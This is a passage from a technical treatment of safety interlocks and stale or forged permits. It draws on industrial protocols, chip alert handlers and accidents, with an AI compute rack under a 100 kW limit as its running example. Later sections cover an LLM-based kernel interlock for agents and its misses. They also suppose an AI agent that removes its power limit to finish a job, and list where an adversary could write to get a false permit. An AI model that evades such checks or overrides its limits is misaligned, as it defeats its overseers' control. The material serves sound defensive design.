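For example, if the rack's logic gets a reply 0.08 seconds after its request and the meter reports a holding time of 0.30 seconds, the reading is at most 0.38 seconds old. The two clocks don't have to be synchronized, because the calculation uses only elapsed times. But if the meter's sensor freezes, the meter may still report a holding time near zero, because its processor keeps copying the same value and treats each copy as new.

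| Method | What it misses | An adversary defeats it by writing to |
|---|---|---|
| Signed timestamp | errors in either clock | either clock |
| Sequence counter | delay | the queue that holds the messages |
| Watchdog | old values that keep arriving | the signal that restarts the timer |
| Signed nonce | values that were old before signing | the sender's stored reading |

Anyone who can use the sender's signing key can also forge new timestamps and answers to nonces.

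When many devices need to show that their evidence is fresh, a central server can instead broadcast a new identifier at intervals, and each device includes the latest one in its evidence. The RFC Editor warns that an adversary who delays these broadcasts can get a receiver to accept evidence from before a device was compromised. Numbering the broadcasts lets receivers detect missing or reordered ones, but not late ones.

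### How industrial protocols combine the methods

PROFIsafe, a protocol for sending safety messages over ordinary factory networks, combines several of these methods. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) lists the errors the protocol must detect. Messages may disappear, repeat, arrive late or out of order, contain damaged data, or reach the wrong device. PROFIsafe uses a checksum to detect damaged data and an address to detect misdirected messages.

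PROFIsafe detects stale messages with a watchdog timer and a number for each message. The timer restarts only when a message arrives with a new number that follows the last one, so a gateway that repeats an old message can't keep it from timing out. The designers chose a 32-bit number because network switches can store messages and release them later, although a single alternating bit would in principle be enough to distinguish a new message from the previous one.

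When PROFIsafe detects an error, it replaces the data with zeros. Zero is a safe command for most motors, but as a power reading it means 0 kW, which the rack's logic would accept. OPC UA Safety, a similar protocol, also substitutes zeros but sets a flag when it does, according to the OPC Foundation's *SafetyProvider and SafetyConsumer*. The rack's logic would have to check that flag before using the number.

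For each reading, an OPC UA Safety receiver starts a timer, sends a numbered request, and accepts only an answer with the same number. The slowly growing queue would therefore cause a denial once the round trip took longer than the timer allowed. In a table of errors and countermeasures, the OPC Foundation's *Safety measures* lists the message number as a defence against repetition, loss and wrong order, but only the timeout as a defence against delay.

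If an answer is damaged, the receiver may discard it and repeat the request, provided the previous error was long enough ago. The retry doesn't restart the timer, so tolerated errors can't extend the life of old data. Before each regular restart, the receiver checks whether the timer has run out. Otherwise, the timer could expire while the receiver was processing an answer, and the expiry would go undetected after the restart.

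These protocols protect against faults but not against forgery. OPC UA Safety's request numbers go up by one each time, so they are predictable, and neither protocol's checksum uses a secret key. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International requires PROFIsafe networks to be inside protected zones, while the OPC standard leaves security to other documents. Similarly, the European railway standard for safety messages, iTeh Standards' *EN 50159:2026* (2026), describes rules for timeliness and sequence, while separate cybersecurity standards cover networks where unauthorized access is a substantial risk.

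### The time to denial

Suppose the rack's draw rises just after the meter has taken a reading, and the meter then fails. The contactor stays closed until the last good reading reaches its maximum age A. The logic may have checked the age a moment earlier, so up to one checking interval C passes before it notices. The contactor then takes a switching time S to open. In the worst case,

time to denial = A + C + S

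and this must be shorter than Sakharov's τ_avail, the time before the interlock can no longer prevent the harm.

With a maximum age of 0.5 seconds, a check every 0.1 seconds and a contactor that opens in 0.05 seconds, the total delay is 0.65 seconds. That is fast enough if an overloaded rack takes five seconds to overheat. If the switch instead controls a 10-gigabit-per-second network link, about 0.8 gigabytes can leave before it opens, so the interlock can limit a leak but can't prevent one that finishes within the delay.

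The age has to run from the measurement, and it is easy to count it from some later event. The OPC Foundation's *Safety communication layer management* gives the worst-case response time for communication as

2 × timeout + one checking cycle

The timeout appears twice for the following reason.

1. The receiver sends a request, and the sender answers it just before the danger appears. The answer therefore shows safe conditions.
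2. The network is slow, and the answer arrives just before the timeout. The receiver accepts it and restarts the timer.
3. The next request or answer goes missing, so the receiver waits for a second full timeout.
4. The timer runs out just after a check, and the receiver notices one cycle later.

By the end of the second timeout, the reading in use is almost two timeouts old, so the maximum age A is twice the timeout.

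An earlier version of the standard counted the timeout only once. Eitner reported the mistake in October 2021, in *Formula for calculation of SFRT value is too optimistic*, and the standard's editors corrected it. With a timeout of 150 milliseconds and a checking cycle of 50 milliseconds, the old formula gives a communication delay of 200 milliseconds and the new one gives 350. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International describes how designers use such figures to decide how far in front of a press to place a light curtain. They assume that a hand moves at up to 2 metres per second, so the communication delay alone would require 70 cm of distance instead of 40 cm.

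Eitner also noted that the lost message and the danger may have the same cause. On the rack, an electrical fault could raise the power draw and disrupt the meter's network connection at once. The worst case may then be much more common than it would be if the two failures were independent.

PROFIsafe's calculation adds up the longest normal delay of each part, plus the extra delay if one part fails and its watchdog has to run out. It assumes that only one part fails at a time. An adversary who can delay messages on several links could use up the watchdog time of several parts in a row, so a designer who expects such an adversary should add up the full watchdog times of all the parts.

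The interlock can also miss a short overload that begins and ends between two readings. In OPC UA Safety, the sender can hold an important value for at least two timeouts so that it is sure to reach the receiver. The rack's meter could similarly report both the current draw and the highest draw since the last successful exchange.

### How many lost messages should the interlock tolerate?

A shorter maximum age gives a faster denial, but it also makes the interlock more sensitive to ordinary message loss. Suppose the rack's meter sends ten readings a second and the network loses 1% of them, each independently of the others. If the interlock denies after n consecutive misses, the average time between false denials is about

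1/(10 × 0.01ⁿ) seconds

If an interlock denies after a single missed reading, it issues a false denial about every 10 seconds. Requiring three misses in a row raises that interval to about 28 hours, and requiring five raises it to about 32 years. Requiring five misses instead of one adds only 0.4 seconds to the time to denial, which seems like an excellent trade-off.

However, real networks often lose messages in bursts, for example while a switch restarts or a motor causes interference. Suppose the overall loss is still 1%, but after each lost message the next one has a 50% chance of also being lost. Bursts then begin about every 20 seconds, and one burst in 16 includes at least five lost messages.

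| Misses before denial | Age of last reading at denial | Time between false denials, independent losses | Time between false denials, bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 28 hours | 80 seconds |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 32 years | 5 minutes |

The 32-year figure depended almost entirely on the assumption that losses are independent. A designer therefore needs to record how long gaps last on the actual network, since the average loss rate doesn't show this. If the gaps are too long for the available time, a second cable on a different route may help. A longer maximum age would also stop the false denials, but it would let the rack run longer without new information.

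Manufacturers' formulas include this cost. In Schneider Electric's *Safety Response Time for SLCv2*, the response time of a system with equal delays on its input and output paths is

2 × processing time + 2 × data duration × (tolerated losses + 1)

so each extra lost packet that the system tolerates adds two data durations. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Entering safety parameters*, instructions from a maker of motor drives, recommends a PROFIsafe watchdog of at least three program cycles, typically 150 milliseconds or more.

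Tolerating missed messages also slightly helps an adversary who can drop them. If the adversary drops messages after the draw has risen, the interlock keeps using the last good reading until it reaches its maximum age. The time-to-denial calculation already covers this case if it uses the worst-case delay, not the average.

### Testing a line that is normally silent

Some safety signals can't easily be continuous. On an OpenTitan chip, many circuits can send alerts about security problems to a central alert handler. Alerts should be rare, so silence normally means all is well. But a failed sender is also silent, and a stop command has the same weakness.

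OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* explains how the alert handler uses pings, or test messages, to check whether a silent sender still works. The handler changes the signal on a pair of wires, and the sender must reply with the same exchange of signals it would use for a real alert. If no reply comes before a timeout, the handler raises an alert itself. It waits a pseudorandom time between pings and picks the alert line at random, so an adversary can't easily predict which line it will test next or when.

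The alert handler itself can also stop working. It sends orders to other circuits, called escalation receivers, which may reset the chip or wipe its secrets. These receivers get no orders most of the time, so the absence of an order doesn't show that the handler has failed. The handler therefore pings them as well, and each receiver measures the time since its last ping. If the pings stop for too long, the receiver carries out its action without an order and keeps it in force until a reset.

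A receiver can only have a firm timeout if the normal gap between pings has an upper limit. The handler therefore pings the escalation receivers in a fixed order and randomizes only the wait. According to lowRISC's *prim_esc_receiver*, which documents the receiving circuit, the longest normal gap is

4 × (2 × 2 × 2¹⁶) = 1,048,576 clock cycles

and the receiver waits four times as long before it acts. With a 100 MHz clock, that would be about 42 milliseconds. The alert lines have no such guarantee, because a random choice can skip a particular line for a long time. A dead alert sender may therefore go unnoticed for longer than a dead handler.

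The protection also depends on how the chip starts up. Software has to turn the pings on, although it can't turn them off afterwards. An escalation receiver starts its timer only when the first ping arrives, so if software never turns the pings on, the receiver can't detect that they are missing. The handler also tests only the alerts that software has enabled and locked. An adversary who can change these settings before they are locked could leave the chip without working tests.

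A sender that is in reset or has no clock signal can't answer pings, which would cause the handler to raise false alarms. To prevent this, the handler's own receiving circuit answers in the sender's place while other parts of the chip report that state. Those reports use multi-bit codes because a false report could hide a failed sender. A successful ping shows only that the sender and its wires respond, so the detector behind the sender could still have failed.

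### Approvals that expire before use

A permit can become stale in the same way as a reading. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied systems in which software proposes a change to its own settings and a large language model (LLM) approves or rejects it. Conditions may change while the model is answering, so the approval's age has to be measured from the time of the observation the model judged, not from the time of its answer.

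The experiments used five simulators, covering a wireless sensor network, cloud computing, a self-repairing online marketplace, image recognition and job scheduling. Each had a fixed rule for an acceptable action, such as packet loss of no more than 10%. Shraga and colleagues recorded a run and checked each proposed action against the rule twice, first under the conditions at the time of the proposal and then under the conditions some steps later. Eight steps would be a two-second delay in a system that acts every quarter of a second.

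After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of job-scheduling cases, the lowest rate, and 48.4% of sensor-network cases, the highest. These figures include rejections that would have become approvals. In the sensor network and the cloud simulator, the rate was already near 48% after one step, so a somewhat faster check would have made little difference. In the marketplace, the rate rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight.

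The more dangerous change is from approval to rejection. Among actions that were acceptable when checked, 3.4% to 24.7% had become unacceptable eight steps later. To reduce this, Shraga and colleagues gave each approval its own maximum age:

maximum age in steps = distance to the limit/recent average change per step

The average gives 10% of its weight to the latest change and 90% to its previous value. The method also sets an upper limit on the result. On the rack, a draw of 80 kW with recent changes of about 2 kW per step would give a maximum age of ten steps, which is enough for an eight-step delay. At 90 kW, the maximum age would be five steps, and the approval would expire before use.

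This method cut the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. Rejecting almost every action could also have done this, so the researchers compared how well the sensor network performed. Applying every approved action gave an average score of −960, where higher is better. The new method scored the same while removing all the expired approvals, whereas a fixed maximum age scored −1,200. A variable maximum age was clearly better here, but the comparison covered only one simulator and one delay.

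The main experiment used the fixed rule as the approver, which separates the effect of time from an LLM's mistakes. In a separate test on the sensor network, four LLMs acted as approvers, and 11.5% to 36.8% of their approvals were invalid eight steps later, though some of those had been wrong from the start. Nobody has yet tested the method on an LLM's own approvals.

The formula resembles the calculation of (100 − P)/r for the rack, but it uses a recent average rate of change instead of the greatest possible rate. A sudden jump can therefore make a reading wrong before it reaches its maximum age, and Shraga and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic, not a guarantee. They also excluded deliberate manipulation. A guarded system that controls its own power draw could keep it steady for a while, which would lengthen the maximum age, and then raise it sharply. For such a system, the interlock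 needs to calculate the maximum age from the physical limit r.

When an approval expires, the system needs a fallback to replace the approved action. The simulators used a fallback chosen for each system, and Shraga and colleagues warn that doing nothing or repeating the previous action isn't automatically safe. On the rack, the fallback is to open the contactor. If the logic repeated its last permit instead, it would reintroduce a held value at the end of the chain.

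## Which faults still pass as permission?

Every code and timer described so far depends on an assumption about how equipment fails, for example, that no fault will produce the right frequency by chance. When the assumption is wrong, a false permit passes every check because its signal is valid and recent. Nobody was trying to defeat the safeguards in the cases below, but an adversary could use several of the same weaknesses.

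### A fault that imitates the valid signal

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. The collision killed nine people, including the operator of the moving train, and sent 52 others to hospital. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the track circuit under the stopped train signalled that the track was empty.

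Like other track circuits, this one detected a train when its wheels diverted a signal and a relay dropped, but it used a coded audio signal instead of a steady voltage. An energized relay meant the track was vacant, and the receiver energized it only if the transmitter's signal had the right frequency, coding and strength.

The false signal came from the transmitter's output transistors, which produced bursts of unwanted oscillation. These bursts spread to the receiver through the metal frame that held both modules. They occurred only while the transmitter was sending, so they matched the code's timing, and the receiver registered them as the signal from the rails. After the crash, investigators found that the relay still indicated an empty track, although both trains were standing on it.

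A code protects against faults that would have to generate it, but this fault copied a code already present nearby. The design relied on the rails being the only path from transmitter to receiver. The AI rack could have the same weakness if its logic sent test pulses to a contact in the meter along one wire and received them on the wire beside it, because pulses could leak between the wires while the contact was open. A sensor that delays its test pulses would expose the leak.

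The fault also depended on a narrow range of settings. Five days before the crash, technicians replaced a part that connects the transmitter to the rails and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% so that the relay would respond reliably. The circuit missed almost every train during those five days at 55%, but in later tests it detected trains at both 30% and 60%.

Most of those trains passed safely. A train that the circuit didn't detect stopped receiving speed commands, but its momentum usually carried it onto the next circuit, which detected it again. The train that was hit entered at about 25 mph, although it was allowed to travel at 45, and stopped entirely within the faulty 225-metre circuit. Losing the speed command stopped the train, as it should in a fail-closed design, but left it where the system couldn't detect it. The system then commanded the train behind to travel at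 55 mph.

Readings from neighbouring circuits contained evidence of the fault. A train can't jump over a section of track, so a circuit that reads vacant while the same train occupies the sections on both sides has probably failed. The control centre's software looked for this pattern, but it raised about 3,000 such alarms a week, along with about 5,000 for circuits that wrongly read occupied, and the alarms cleared themselves. If every sign of a train vanished for 30 seconds, the software deleted the train from the display without an alarm. This rule was meant to remove the more than 1,000 "ghost" trains that flickering circuits created each week, but it could also remove a real train.

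NTSB recommended checking the occupancy data in real time and alerting staff automatically when a train disappeared from the data. The manufacturer's maintenance tests would not have found the fault, since they measured voltages and frequencies but not the detailed shape of the signal. Metro later tested 1,482 circuits for the oscillation. It reached the receiver in 82 of them, and in eight of those it was strong enough to need correction. IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure* reports NTSB's view that applying the lessons of a 2005 near-collision at Rosslyn station across the system would have identified the faulty circuit before the crash.

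Comparing neighbouring circuits works well when one of them fails alone. It would protect much less against someone who could alter the occupancy signals of several circuits and keep them consistent.

### A frozen reading and a disabled backup

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was feeding petrol into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in England. *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards, explains how the tank overflowed. At 03:05 the next morning its level gauge stuck, and the display showed the same level from then on. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 05:37, and the vapour exploded soon after 06:00, injuring more than 40 people but killing nobody.

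The gauge's three high-level alarms all used the same frozen reading, so none sounded. A live zero or a range check would not have caught the fault, because the reading was a normal level for a tank that was still filling. A timestamp would also have missed it if the electronics had put a new time on each copy of the stuck value.

What could have exposed the fault was a comparison with the flow of petrol. Over any period,

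expected change in volume = (inflow − outflow) × time

The pipeline was delivering 550 cubic metres an hour until shortly before the explosion. If all of this went into the tank and none left, ten minutes would add about 92 cubic metres, or 1.5% of the tank's capacity. A level that stayed constant for ten minutes would therefore have been suspicious more than two hours before the overflow. It would not have proved a fault, because a tank could supply road tankers while it filled from a pipeline. The supervisors also had no independent display of this pipeline's flow rate. According to the Competent Authority, later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm when the level didn't match the filling data.

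A simpler test is possible because a working power meter's readings usually vary slightly: the AI rack's logic could deny permission after a run of identical readings. Suppose a healthy meter takes ten readings a second and each has an independent one-in-four chance of repeating the previous value. Ten repeats in a row would then happen by chance about every 39 hours, and twenty less than once in 4,000 years. Waiting for twenty repeats adds two seconds to the response, which is acceptable if an overloaded rack takes five seconds to overheat. However, an idle rack may draw exactly the same power for minutes, so the repeats may be far from independent. An adversary who can write the readings can also defeat the test by adding small variations.

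Tank 912 had a backup, an independent switch set above the gauge's alarm levels. If the tank's floating lid rose far enough, it would lift a weight, tripping the switch and closing the inlet valves. To test the switch, a technician raised a lever and then returned it to its normal, horizontal position. The lever could also drop below horizontal, a position meant for testing the same model when it was installed to detect low levels. On this tank, that position disabled the switch.

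A padlock was supposed to hold the switch's lever horizontal. The installers apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and left it off. Without it, the lever could fall into the disabled position, or stay there after a test that the switch had passed. A disabled switch gave the same signal as a working switch in a tank that wasn't full.

A contact that carried current only when the lever was horizontal would have revealed the problem if wired into an energized loop. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, which is even better because it removes the dangerous position.

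The gauge had stuck 14 times in the 102 days before the explosion. Supervisors sometimes cleared the fault by raising the gauge to the top and letting it settle again, and they didn't always log the fault. The site therefore depended heavily on a switch whose failure nobody had noticed.

### A counter that reaches the permissive value

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, used software for many safety functions that hardware had performed in earlier models. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. The last, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, resulted from a one-byte variable.

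A turntable in the machine moved different equipment into the beam's path. In one position, a light helped staff line up the patient. The beam was not supposed to come on in this position, because the parts that spread it or converted it to X-rays were out of its path.

The program checked the position only when the variable, called Class3, was not zero. During setup, the program repeated a test routine several hundred times and added one to Class3 on each pass. Class3 was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 gave 0 and the program skipped the check on every 256th pass.

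On 17 January 1987, the operator gave the "set" command at such a moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. The machine paused, and the operator told it to continue. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the 86 prescribed. He already had terminal cancer, and died in April from complications of the overdose.

Class3 looks like a fairly good code, since only one of its 256 values skips the check. The formula k/V from the discussion of encoding would give a false permit once in 256 faults. But no fault was necessary here, because the working program stepped through all 256 values in turn. If the operator's command falls on a random pass, the chance of skipping the check is 1 in 256 *each time*. This is also rare enough to escape testing. The probability that 100 attempts all miss it is

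(255/256)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.68

and the manufacturer's investigators were indeed unable to reproduce the fault.

The manufacturer changed the software to set Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass. A two-byte counter would only have reduced the error rate to 1 in 65,536. A safer design would have no value that skips the check, or at least would not use zero, because cleared memory also contains zero.

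A 1983 safety analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for this number, and the analysis apparently considered only hardware failures. Failure rates for parts can't predict a programming error that recurs on every 256th pass.

The manufacturer also added hardware protection, including an independent sensor and interlock for the turntable and a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too strong. The older Therac-20 shows how much such protection can matter. A different software error in the Therac-25 caused two fatal overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20 had the same error, but separate circuits prevented its beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the error only blew fuses and tripped breakers on the Therac-20, sometimes three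 times a week when new students were using it. A physicist there worked out the cause only after hearing about the accidents in Texas.

### A signal that reports the command

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then failed to close. A lamp in the control room showed that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean the valve was closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators also misjudged how much water the system held and cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which led to severe damage to the reactor core.

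The plant had installed the lamp after the same kind of valve failure a year earlier. The lamp could show that the command was missing, but it could not show this fault, which was downstream of the point where the lamp got its signal.

At Buncefield, the supervisors' screens showed a red emergency stop button that was meant to close the valves on all the tanks. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know this.

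The lamp only informed the operators, but the same error can occur in an interlock. Suppose the AI rack's contactor has welded shut. The logic sends the command to open and records the contactor as open. A second interlock then uses that record as permission to unlock the cabinet door, although the rack is still live.

The door's interlock could instead use a small auxiliary contact that moves with the contactor's main contacts. This detects a weld if the two are rigidly linked. Measuring the voltage on the rack's side of the contactor is more direct and would also detect a forgotten second power feed. But a broken voltmeter may show zero, so this measurement needs a live zero or a regular test with a known voltage.

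Feedback also makes an attack harder. If the door relied on the logic's records, an attacker who could write only to those records could make a closed contactor appear open. With a direct voltage measurement, the attacker would have to reach the voltmeter or its signal path.

### A watchdog refreshed by the wrong part

A watchdog can detect a failure only if that failure stops the signal that refreshes it. Many small controllers have a main program and a timer routine that interrupts it at fixed intervals. If the timer routine sends the refresh, the signal can continue after the main program hangs, and the watchdog will miss the fault. Designers may be tempted to put the refresh there because the timer routine always runs on time.

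If the rack's main program gets stuck waiting for a reading from the meter, the timer routine still interrupts it every 10 milliseconds and refreshes the watchdog. The contactor stays closed if the last output was a permit, even though the program is no longer comparing the rack's draw with 100 kW. Watchdogs that also reject early refreshes would miss this fault too, because the timer's refreshes are regular.

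The refresh should depend on the work the watchdog is supposed to monitor. In a simple version, the program sets a separate flag after each of four steps: reading the meter, checking the reading's range, checking its age, and writing the output. The timer routine refreshes the watchdog only if all four flags are set, and then clears them. If the main program gets stuck, at least one flag stays clear and the watchdog times out.

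The flags don't show whether the program did the steps in the right order. To check this, a separate watchdog circuit can send the program a new starting number r in each cycle. At each step, the program replaces r with

2r + s

where s is the number of the step. If r starts at 5, steps 1, 2 and 3 produce 11, 24 and 51. Leaving out step 2 gives 25, and swapping steps 1 and 2 gives 53. The watchdog accepts only 51, so a routine that repeats an old answer will usually fail in the next cycle, when the starting number is different.

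Even the right answer shows only that the program went through the steps. The program would still get it if the meter were frozen, and software that had taken control of the program could calculate it without doing the checks.

PROFIsafe's message numbers can prevent a similar mistake over a network only if they depend on the measuring program. If a communications chip increased the number by itself, it could keep sending the last reading as new long after the measuring program had stopped.

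### Redundancy that design tools remove

OpenTitan's warning that chip design tools may merge a value and its opposite into one register makes sense given how those tools simplify circuits. Suppose register *a* stores a value and register *b* stores its opposite. In a working circuit,

b = NOT a

at every step. A fault detector that raises an alarm when *a* and *b* are equal seems as redundant as the second register, because in a working circuit they never are. The tool preserves the behaviour of a circuit without faults, but the second register is useful only when there is a fault.

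If each register flips independently with probability 10⁻³, the chance that both flip and produce a consistent but wrong pair is 10⁻⁶. After the tool merges them, one flip is enough, so a false permit is a thousand times as likely. Ordinary tests won't reveal the difference because both versions of the circuit give the same output for every input.

The tool may also remove only part of the protection. OpenTitan describes circuits in which both halves of a duplicated path remain but only one affects the result. Sparse state codes are also at risk, because a tool may treat invalid words as unreachable and remove the logic that would withdraw the permit if the controller reached one.

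Designers can protect such parts by marking them "dont_touch", or "size_only", which lets the tool change their size but not their function. OpenTitan also recommends a special register component for storing sparse states. The designer still has to inspect the finished circuit, since an instruction may be missing or apply to the wrong part. Compilers can cause the same problem in software by removing a second check of a value when they detect nothing that could have changed it since the first.

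Someone who can change the design tool's settings could also remove the protection on purpose, and the chip would still pass its ordinary tests.

### A well-formed wrong answer

Some interlocks for AI agents use a language model to decide whether an action is dangerous. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes one for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface through which agents use tools such as file readers and web services. It is part of the operating system's kernel, which the agent is not supposed to be able to change. It checks each request in six layers. Five apply fixed rules, such as limits on how often an agent may use a tool. The other sends the request to a language model and compares the model's scores for "Safe" and "Dangerous".

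If the model is unavailable, the interlock denies every request. Son points out that this rule doesn't cover "garbage-but-confident" output, meaning a probability that is well formed but wrong. The main protections against such output are a calibration check at startup and a layer of 12 policy rules.

Son tested the system on 101 requests that he had written and labelled himself. It blocked 30 of the 37 dangerous requests but let seven through, and it wrongly blocked nine of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it caught only ten dangerous requests. One missed command would have broken a website by renaming all the files in its directory so that they became hidden. The model treated this as harmless renaming.

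A better encoding, such as sending "safe" as a 32-bit word, would not have prevented this mistake. It would protect the verdict on its way to the switch, but the verdict was already wrong when it was sent.

The interlock also permits some requests that the model does recognize as dangerous. It denies a request only if the model answers "dangerous" with a confidence above 0.90. Between 0.70 and 0.90, it permits the request and logs a warning. If the confidence is an accurate probability, the cost inequality from the first section justifies a threshold of 0.90 only when

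cost of a false denial = 9 × cost of a false permit

Son chose this threshold to reduce false denials and acknowledges that 0.70 would catch more dangerous requests. Even 0.70 implies that a false denial is 2.3 times as bad as a false permit, which may be reasonable for reading a public file but hardly for erasing a disk.

The published procedure has the same weakness as the rule "deny if x > 100; otherwise permit". If a software error made the confidence NaN, it would not be greater than 0.90, so the request would pass this layer and go on to the policy rules. A stricter interlock would permit a request only if the model output "safe" with a confidence inside a specified range. This would block NaN and doubtful cases, but it would still permit a request that the model wrongly classified as safe with high confidence.

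A second checker may catch some of those mistakes. If two checkers each missed 19% of dangerous requests, as this one did, and their errors were independent, they would both miss only about 3.6%. But two language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, and then the second would add little. A fixed rule that prevents the agent from changing the website's directory would be more reliable against that danger, because it doesn't depend on the model interpreting the command correctly.

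Test requests with known answers could work like the pings on OpenTitan's alert lines. They would probably reveal a damaged model or one loaded by mistake, which matters because the system doesn't verify the model file at startup. They would be less useful for finding a model that is wrong only about unusual requests.

The 19% miss rate applies to a fixed list of requests. An agent that can choose its own wording might find requests that pass much more often, so the rate is weak evidence of how well the interlock would resist deliberate deception.

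### Mechanisms and remedies

| Mechanism | Why the encoding missed it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fault imitates the valid signal (Washington Metro) | The coded signal reached the receiver by a second path | Isolate the transmitter from the receiver and compare neighbouring circuits in real time |
| Frozen reading (Buncefield gauge) | The value was plausible | Compare it with the flow or an independent sensor |
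| Disabled backup (Buncefield switch) | Disabled and untripped switches gave the same signal | Remove the disabled position or monitor the lever |
| Counter overflow (Therac-25) | Normal counting reached the value that skipped the check | Always run the check and add an independent hardware interlock |
| Command reported as state (Three Mile Island) | The lamp got its signal from the command, not the valve | Measure the valve's position or the flow through it |
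| Watchdog refreshed by a timer | The timer kept working after the main program stopped | Refresh only after all the required steps |
| Redundancy removed by design tools | One register supplied both halves of the code | Protect both registers and inspect the finished circuit |
| Well-formed wrong answer (Governed MCP) | A wrong "safe" is still a valid answer | Add fixed limits that don't depend on the model's judgement |

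## What if the guarded system can send commands to the switch?

Unlike the stuck gauge at Buncefield or the overflowing counter in the Therac-25, software on the AI rack may have an aim. An AI agent could remove the 100 kW limit because it gets in the way of finishing a job, and an intruder who had taken over the rack could want more computation than its owner allows. If either can write to the interlock, the rack in effect issues its own permits. In 2017, malware called Triton did reach a comparable device, a safety controller meant to shut down a petrochemical plant when its ordinary controls fail.

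### Why a checksum doesn't stop a forged message

A checksum is a short number that the sender calculates from a message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. Suppose the checksum is the remainder after dividing the reading by 7. The sender then transmits 130 kW as "130, 4". If noise changes the 130 to 131, the receiver calculates 5 and rejects the message. But anyone who wants the receiver to accept 80 kW can divide 80 by 7 and send "80, 3".

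Many real systems use a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which also takes a remainder but uses a binary form of division and a much longer divisor. *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), a report for the US aviation regulator, gives the probability that random data matches a k-bit check value as 1/2ᵏ. For 32 bits, that is 1 in 4.3 billion, the same as for a 32-bit permit word. A CRC is even better at catching small errors. Ethernet's CRC catches every error of up to five flipped bits in messages of up to 268 bits.

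These figures don't apply to an adversary who can write whole messages. The divisor is part of the published standard, so the adversary can compute a valid checksum and the forged message will always pass. A 64-bit CRC wouldn't prevent this, and neither would a cryptographic hash that anyone can calculate without a key. Even an adversary who can flip bits but can't read the message may get past a CRC, because it misses the same patterns of flips whatever the message contains. NIST's glossary entry *cyclic redundancy check* describes the method as one for data in which people expect accidental changes.

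Safety calculations can obscure this. *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (2022) gives a formula for how often an ordinary message will pass for a safety message. It starts from a default rate of 10⁻³ such messages per hour for each device and multiplies this by the chance that each protective field is right by coincidence. With a 16-bit address and a 32-bit checksum, those two fields alone reduce the rate to

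10⁻³ × 2⁻¹⁶ × 2⁻³² ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ per hour

An adversary fills in both fields correctly, so both factors become 1. The adversary also chooses how many messages to send, so the 10⁻³ no longer applies either.

### What a secret key adds

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. Without the key, an adversary can only guess the tag. Doebbert, Merli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain*, worked out the odds for a radio protocol that connects factory sensors and had no security measures in its specification. They assumed that the receiver allows three tries before it rejects further messages from that device. With a 32-bit tag, the chance of a successful guess is about

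3/2³² ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

With a 16-bit tag, the chance would be 4.6 in 100,000 per minute, above the target of 1 in 100,000. A single guess at a 32-bit tag is as likely to succeed as a random error is to pass a 32-bit CRC, but the tag's odds hold against anyone who lacks the key.

The protocol has room for three messages every 5 milliseconds, or 600 a second. Without the cut-off after three tries, unlimited guessing at that rate would succeed after about 83 days on average. However, the cut-off also means that three bad messages can block a sensor until someone reconfigures the connection.

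Doebbert and colleagues rated each type of attack by its effect on safety. Jamming the radio, flooding it with messages and replaying old ones affected only availability, because safety equipment enters a safe state when valid messages stop arriving on time. They rated a leaked key and a sensor under an adversary's control as dangerous, because either one lets the adversary produce valid messages.

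A system with a MAC still needs a CRC, because a CRC always catches certain kinds of small errors that a short MAC tag catches only with high probability. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) describes a system that uses a MAC against manipulation and a CRC against random errors. Encryption can undermine the calculations behind a CRC. Doebbert and colleagues note that an encrypted safety message may decrypt to something completely different from what the sender intended. The designer then has to assume that each bit is wrong with probability 0.5, so the CRC's guarantee of catching small errors is of little use.

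### Five things an adversary could write to

A MAC protects a message in transit but not a limit stored in the receiver. An adversary could get a false permit by writing to any of several parts of the interlock. Suppose again that the rack is drawing 130 kW.

| Write access to | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The permit | The contactor stays closed whatever the logic decides |
| The reading | The logic receives 80 kW |
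| The settings | The logic uses a higher limit, a different scale or another rack's meter, or the signal for denial now means permit |
| The clock | An old reading of 80 kW never reaches its maximum age |
| The reset or bypass | The power comes back after a denial, or the interlock no longer has any effect |

The settings are especially attractive to an attacker because one change can last for months. Raising the limit to 1,000 kW takes a single write, whereas an attacker forging readings has to keep sending them, ten times a second in the rack's case, and the false permit ends soon after they stop. Once the limit is raised, every reading is genuine, recent and within the meter's range, so the messages pass their checks.

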